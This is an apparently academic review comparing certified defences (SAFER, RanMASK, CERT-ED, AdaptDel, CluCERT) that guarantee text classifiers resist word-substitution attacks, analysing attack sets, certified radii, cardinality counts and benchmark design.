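Text length also matters more for classifying topics than for classifying sentiment. On AGNEWS, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler rises from 30.4% for stories of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for those of more than 50. On SST2, it stays between 12.4% and 15.2% at every sentence length. Zeng and colleagues explain that longer news stories contain more words about their topic, while longer film-review sentences don't contain many more opinion words. They masked 90% of the words on AGNEWS and 30% on SST2, so the difference isn't due to the task alone.

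## How to compare certificates that assume different attackers

SAFER certifies 87.35% of IMDB reviews against every combination of listed synonyms. In the experiments in *CERT-ED*, masking or deleting 90% of the words gives a median certified radius of 2 on IMDB, which means that at least half of the reviews get the right label and keep it after any two replacements. Both results can therefore be stated as shares of reviews, but 87.35% and 50% can't be used to rank the two methods, because the two attackers can submit different texts.

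### When one guarantee implies another

For a given classifier, one certificate implies another if its attack set contains the other's.

| Certificate | What else it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Any-word, radius d | Safety against up to d swaps from any synonym list | More than d listed swaps, added or removed words |
| Edit distance, radius r | Everything that an any-word radius of r guarantees | Most texts with more than r words replaced |
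| Synonym-list, R = L | Safety against fewer swaps and against shorter lists | Every word off the list |

An any-word radius of d covers an attacker who can make unlimited swaps from a synonym list only if at most d words in the text have listed synonyms. Few film reviews meet that condition. The lists of Jia and colleagues give each word at most eight synonyms, so a typical IMDB review, which has 10³¹ variants, must contain more than 30 words that the attacker can change. A radius of 2 covers changes to at most two of those words at a time.

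Robustness to a few arbitrary word changes does not imply robustness to any number of synonym swaps, or vice versa. Suppose a positive review uses "good" five times and never uses "bad", and the synonym list for "good" is {good, fine, decent}. One classifier outputs "positive" if "good" appears more often than "bad". Changing two words leaves at least three uses of "good" and at most two of "bad", so its radius is 2. But an attacker can change its output by replacing every "good" with "fine". Another classifier uses only the first opinion word and treats "good", "fine" and "decent" as the same word. No listed swap changes its output, but replacing that first opinion word with "bad" does.

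Two certificates can be compared when one attacker's options include all of the other's. CISS, by Zhao and colleagues, certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews on the unfiltered lists of Jia and colleagues. The language-model filter only removes words from those lists, so CISS must certify at least 76.45% of the same reviews on the filtered lists, where Jia and colleagues reached 74.2% with interval bounds. The lead is small, and the two groups may have tested different reviews.

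Replacing two words takes at most two edits, so CERT-ED's median radius of 2 on IMDB guarantees everything that RanMASK's does and also covers added and removed words. On AGNEWS, with 90% of the words hidden or deleted, RanMASK's median radius is 4 and CERT-ED's is 3. Neither attack set contains the other there, so the better choice depends on whether the attacker is more likely to replace a fourth word or to add a word.

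### Counting the texts in an attack set

*CERT-ED* proposes comparing certificates in such cases by certified cardinality, the number of texts a certificate covers, much as researchers compare image certificates of different shapes by volume. For an any-word certificate, this number is exactly the sum of C(L, j) × (V − 1)ʲ over j from 0 to d, as before, with V set to the 50,265 words that the experiments assume. A certificate of radius 2 for a 200-word review covers about 5 × 10¹³ texts.

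Counting the texts within a given edit distance is harder, since different edits can produce the same text. For example, deleting either "very" from "very very good" gives "very good". An exact count is possible but slow, so *CERT-ED* uses a lower bound from a 2020 paper by Charalampopoulos and colleagues. The paper's main result is that "unary words", sequences that repeat a single symbol, have the fewest neighbours.

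The neighbours of such a sequence are easy to count. Take a text made of L copies of one word, and an altered text with i extra words in which j words differ from the repeated one. The edit distance between them is the larger of i and j, because each added word can also be one of the different ones. For a radius of r, the altered texts that are no shorter than the original therefore number

the sum over i from 0 to r, and over j from 0 to r, of C(L + i, j) × 50,264ʲ

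Shorter texts add very little to the total, which is roughly r + 1 times the count for an any-word certificate with the same radius. The published results match this. In the group of SatNews articles that average 398 words, the median certificates at a rate of 80% and a radius of 2 contain 10^14.30 texts for RanMASK and 10^14.79 for CERT-ED, a ratio of about 3.

For a long text with few repeated words, the true ratio is closer to 2ʳ, since each new word can either replace an old one or be inserted beside it. At radius r = 6, the bound gives a ratio of about 7, while the true ratio is about 64. *CERT-ED* likewise states that the bound is typically too low by one order of magnitude.

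On SatNews, CERT-ED's certificates contain up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. This corresponds to only one or two more edits, and the gain reported for AdaptDel likewise corresponds to only a few. For a 385-word article, raising the radius from 7 to 8 multiplies the number of texts by about 2.4 million, and also covering additions and removals at radius 8 multiplies it again by at least 9.

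The size of the gain also depends on the assumed vocabulary. The figure of 50,265 comes from RoBERTa, whose vocabulary consists of words and pieces of words, but the attacker in these experiments edits whole words separated by spaces. If misspellings raised the number of possible words to a million, each additional replacement would multiply the count by about 20 times as much, even though the radii and the classifiers would stay the same.

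The length of the input also affects how many texts a certificate contains. With 80% of the words hidden, RanMASK has a median radius of 2 on both AGNEWS and SatNews, but the median certificate contains 10^12.25 texts on AGNEWS and 10^14.30 on SatNews, because SatNews articles are longer and have more positions to change.

### Why a larger count can be a weaker guarantee

Certified cardinality works reasonably well for comparing masking with deletion, because both certificates allow any replacement word. It doesn't work when one of the certificates uses a synonym list.

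For a 200-word review in which 100 words have four synonyms each, the synonym-list attack set with R = L contains 5¹⁰⁰ texts, or about 10⁷⁰. The synonym certificate therefore covers about 10⁵⁶ times as many texts as an any-word certificate with a radius of 2. Among texts with only one or two changed words, the any-word certificate covers more.

| Words changed | Texts in the synonym-list set | Texts in the any-word set, radius 2 |
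|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 400 | 10,052,800 |
| Exactly 2 | 79,200 | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 3 or more | about 10⁷⁰ | 0 |

The list covers only one in 25,000 of the possible one-word changes, so an attacker who replaces a single word with an unexpected one will almost always produce a text outside the larger set.

Nearly all of the 10⁷⁰ texts contain far more swaps than existing attack programs make. Each of the 100 words can stay as it is or take one of four other forms, so the average text in the set has 80 swaps. *TextAttack*'s version of the genetic attack may change at most 20% of the words, or 40 here. Fewer than one in 10¹⁷ of the texts stay within that limit.

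Counting the texts in a certificate's attack set doesn't show whether the certificate covers the texts that attackers are likely to submit, because a count gives every text the same weight. Almost all of the 5 × 10¹³ texts in the any-word count replace two words with unrelated ones, such as "gravel" and "seventeen", which a real attacker would rarely choose. One could estimate coverage of likely attacks directly by running several attack programs on an undefended classifier and counting how many of the successful texts fall inside each certificate's attack set.

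### The defender's noise is not the attacker's choice

Some comparisons go wrong because they classify a certificate by the noise the defender samples. In a table of earlier methods, Zhang and colleagues give SAFER and RanMASK the same entry for substitution, "Uniform / ℓ₀". Both methods do use uniform noise and count the words changed (ℓ₀), but SAFER's attacker must choose from listed synonyms, while RanMASK's may use any word.

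The objection that SAFER's uniform noise is unrealistic treats the noise as an assumption about attackers. Uniform noise may lower the vote share, but SAFER's theorem holds for any choice of listed synonyms, including the most damaging ones.

The noise can differ widely from the attacks that the certificate covers. SAFER draws words from perturbation sets of up to 100 words, but its certificate covers only replacements from the synonym sets. AdaptDel's noise only deletes words, but its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues explain that the noise has to make nearby texts produce similar random variants but doesn't have to imitate the attack.

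A certificate's attack set consists of the altered texts that its theorem covers. Conditions that the proof doesn't use, such as RanMASK's condition on meaning, don't restrict this set.

### Other differences behind the two IMDB figures

Even with the same attack set, the two IMDB results wouldn't be directly comparable, because the experiments differ in several other ways.

| | SAFER | RanMASK and deletion in *CERT-ED* |
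|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Listed synonyms at every position | Any words at 2 positions |
| Figure reported | Certified accuracy | Median certified radius |
| Base model | BERT | RoBERTa |
| Reviews tested | 1,250 | 25,000 |
| Variants used for the certificate | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Error probability per review | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The base model affects both accuracy and the vote. Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer of BERT on their random variants, while *CERT-ED* fully fine-tuned its RoBERTa classifiers. A classifier's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on unaltered text. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK classifies 86.87% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, so its certified accuracy would fall slightly short of SAFER's 87.35% even if every correct prediction had a certificate.

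The choice of confidence bound also affects how many changes can be certified. SAFER uses Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts the same amount from the observed vote share however lopsided the vote is. If all 5,000 variants agree and every changed word has an overlap of 0.99, SAFER can certify 64 changes. The Clopper–Pearson bound would allow 68 with the same sample and error probability.

Two methods that process the same number of variants may need different amounts of computing time. With 90% of the words hidden or deleted, RanMASK takes an average of 13.3 seconds to certify an IMDB review, and CERT-ED takes 3.3 seconds. In the time RanMASK needs for 4,000 variants, CERT-ED could process about 16,000, which would halve its sampling error.

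Papers also count changes in different units. RanMASK counts whole words, while Chen and colleagues measured the radii of their safety filters in tokens. If an attacker changes "football" to "fo0tba1l", the new spelling may have more tokens. A certificate for token replacements then doesn't cover the change at any radius, because the token sequence has a different length.

The same radius covers a smaller share of a longer text. A radius of two words is about 5% of an average AGNEWS story but less than 1% of an average IMDB review. For synonym certificates, length matters mainly because a longer review gives the attacker more words with low overlap to choose from.

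Finally, the synonym list itself has to match, as the drop in SAFER's score on the lists that Zhao and colleagues used suggests.

### A common test for both kinds of defence

A fair test would fix the attack sets first, then score every method on each one. It would use the same test texts, the same base model trained on each method's own noise, and the same error probability. It would also use public synonym lists and include the accuracy on unaltered text with each result.

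Ye and colleagues test SAFER only with R = L, but their theorem holds for any R. Evaluating R = 1, 2, 3 and so on needs no new votes, because R affects only the number of overlaps in the product. If the gap between the top two vote shares is 0.8 after allowing for sampling error, the product of the overlaps must exceed 0.6.

| Changes allowed | Review A: next overlap | Review A: product | Review B: next overlap | Review B: product |
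|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.641 | 0.90 | 0.504 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0.641 | 1 | 0.504 |

Review A is certified against any number of listed swaps, while review B is certified against a single swap. If a certificate must cover any number of swaps (R = L), review B counts as a failure, and the results don't show that it is protected against one swap.

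SAFER's curve would start at its accuracy on unaltered text and fall to the published figure at R = L. For the CNN with K = 100, the curve must therefore lie between 88.09% and 81.16%. For BERT, the lowest point is 87.35%.

An any-word method's certified accuracy at radius d also holds against up to d swaps from the same lists, with no new proof. The lists don't increase the overlap, so they help only by ruling out changes to words without synonyms. If a review has only four words with synonyms, for example, a radius of 4 is enough for a certificate with R = L.

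The published results already determine parts of this comparison. The table uses CERT-ED's deletion method at a 90% rate, which avoids the uncertainty about β in the RanMASK rerun.

| What the attacker may do | SAFER with BERT | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 87.35% | 88.26% |
| Make up to 2 listed swaps | at least 87.35% | at least 50% |
| Make up to 3 listed swaps | at least 87.35% | under 50%, unless many reviews have fewer than 3 changeable words |
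| Swap every word that has a listed synonym | 87.35% | no certificate for reviews with more than 6 such words |
| Replace any 1 or 2 words with anything | 0% | at least 50% |

SAFER gets 0% in the last row because words from different synonym chains have an overlap of 0. The other figures come from different models and test samples, so a new experiment could move them by a few points. It is unlikely to show that one method is best against every attacker, because each does far better against the attacker its noise was designed for.

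Full curves also keep the result from depending on the choice of one setting. *CERT-ED* shows one noise level per dataset in its main results. At the level shown for AGNEWS, 80%, CERT-ED's median certificate contains about 2.5 times as many texts as RanMASK's. At 90%, RanMASK's contains about 18,000 times as many as CERT-ED's, although this lead may depend on β. The appendix gives both results and describes AGNEWS as mixed, but the main table gives only the 80% result.

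Existing comparisons cover parts of such a test. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as the first benchmark of certified accuracy and radius for four kinds of word edit, but the radius has a different unit for each kind, from synonym ranks to distances between vectors. Huang and colleagues (2025) compared AdaptDel with RanMASK and CERT-ED. Their main result, a gain in certified cardinality, does not show how AdaptDel compares with SAFER on a synonym list.

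### CluCERT and its baselines

Wang and colleagues claim that the theorem behind CluCERT, the 2025 method that fills hidden positions with similar words, covers every text that differs from the original in at most d positions, which is an any-word attack set. CluCERT is easy to mistake for a synonym-list defence because they introduce the problem with an airline review in which changing "thoughtful" to "polite" alters a language model's judgement, and because their noise takes replacements from WordNet, nearby word vectors and specialist word lists.

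The table compares the average certified radius of CluCERT, RanMASK and SelfDenoise, Ji and colleagues' method in which a language model repairs the masked text. All three use ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and first shorten each text to its most important words. The table includes results for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT without clustering | CluCERT |
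|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| AGNEWS | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

Using the same model and shortening step makes this comparison fairer than quoting radii from separate papers. But it puts RanMASK at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues query ChatGPT-3.5 without training it on masked text, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained their classifiers on such text. The averages also can't be compared with the AGNEWS medians in other papers, which were computed on full texts with a different base model.

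The more serious problem is that the three methods give different guarantees. RanMASK's variants don't depend on the hidden words, and SelfDenoise's don't have to, because its language model can work from the masked text alone. CluCERT's substitutes do depend on the hidden words, so its larger radii don't establish greater certified robustness against an attacker who may replace any word.

The factor γ doesn't solve this problem. For each pair of texts within d changes of each other and each mask that leaves a changed word visible, Wang and colleagues consider the probability that the two variants get different labels. They define γ as the highest of these probabilities and assume that the mask fully determines how the gaps are filled. If the classifier always gives the same text the same label, each probability is either 0 or 1, so a single pair with different labels makes γ equal to 1.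 In practice, they replace γ with the top label's vote share, assuming that the label doesn't depend on whether a changed word is visible.

Clustering can enlarge the radius further without making the classifier more stable. Suppose a 40-word text has two possible labels, the noise hides 90% of the words, and the classifier assigns the top label to 700 of 1,000 variants. If we ignore sampling error and set γ to 1, this share of 0.70 gives a radius of 2. If we then count only the largest cluster, and 540 of its 600 variants get the top label, the share rises to 0.90 and the radius to 4. But an attack could change which variants belong to the largest cluster, and the theorem doesn't limit that effect.

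Wang and colleagues' second theorem is meant to show that clustering always increases the radius. It assumes that clustering raises the top label's share and lowers all the others, and its formula rounds the resulting gain down to a whole number. For a 40-word text with four words visible and γ = 1, widening the gap by 0.02 adds 0.095 to the radius, which rounds down to zero. In the experiments, clustering raises the average radius on SST2 by 0.07, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as separate samples of 2,000 sentences.

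The GSM8K results are hard to reconcile with an attacker who can replace any word. If a problem begins with "Anna has three apples", changing "three" to "five" usually changes the correct answer. A solver with a certified radius of 1 would have to give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. CluCERT's average radius of 1.16 therefore suggests that the solver often ignores numbers or that the formula overstates the radius. The same concern applies to RanMASK's average of 0.80.

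A synonym-list certificate would suit CluCERT's noise better. SAFER would then be the natural baseline, but Wang and colleagues don't include it. Suppose the noise keeps each word with probability 0.1 and otherwise draws from a pool of ten synonyms that includes the word itself. Any two words in that pool have an overlap of 0.9. Without the clustering step, a unanimous vote could certify up to six listed swaps, the same number as 90% masking, but the classifier would read complete sentences instead of masked ones. SAFER with the same ten words as its perturbation set would have an overlap of 1 and could certify any number of listed swaps.
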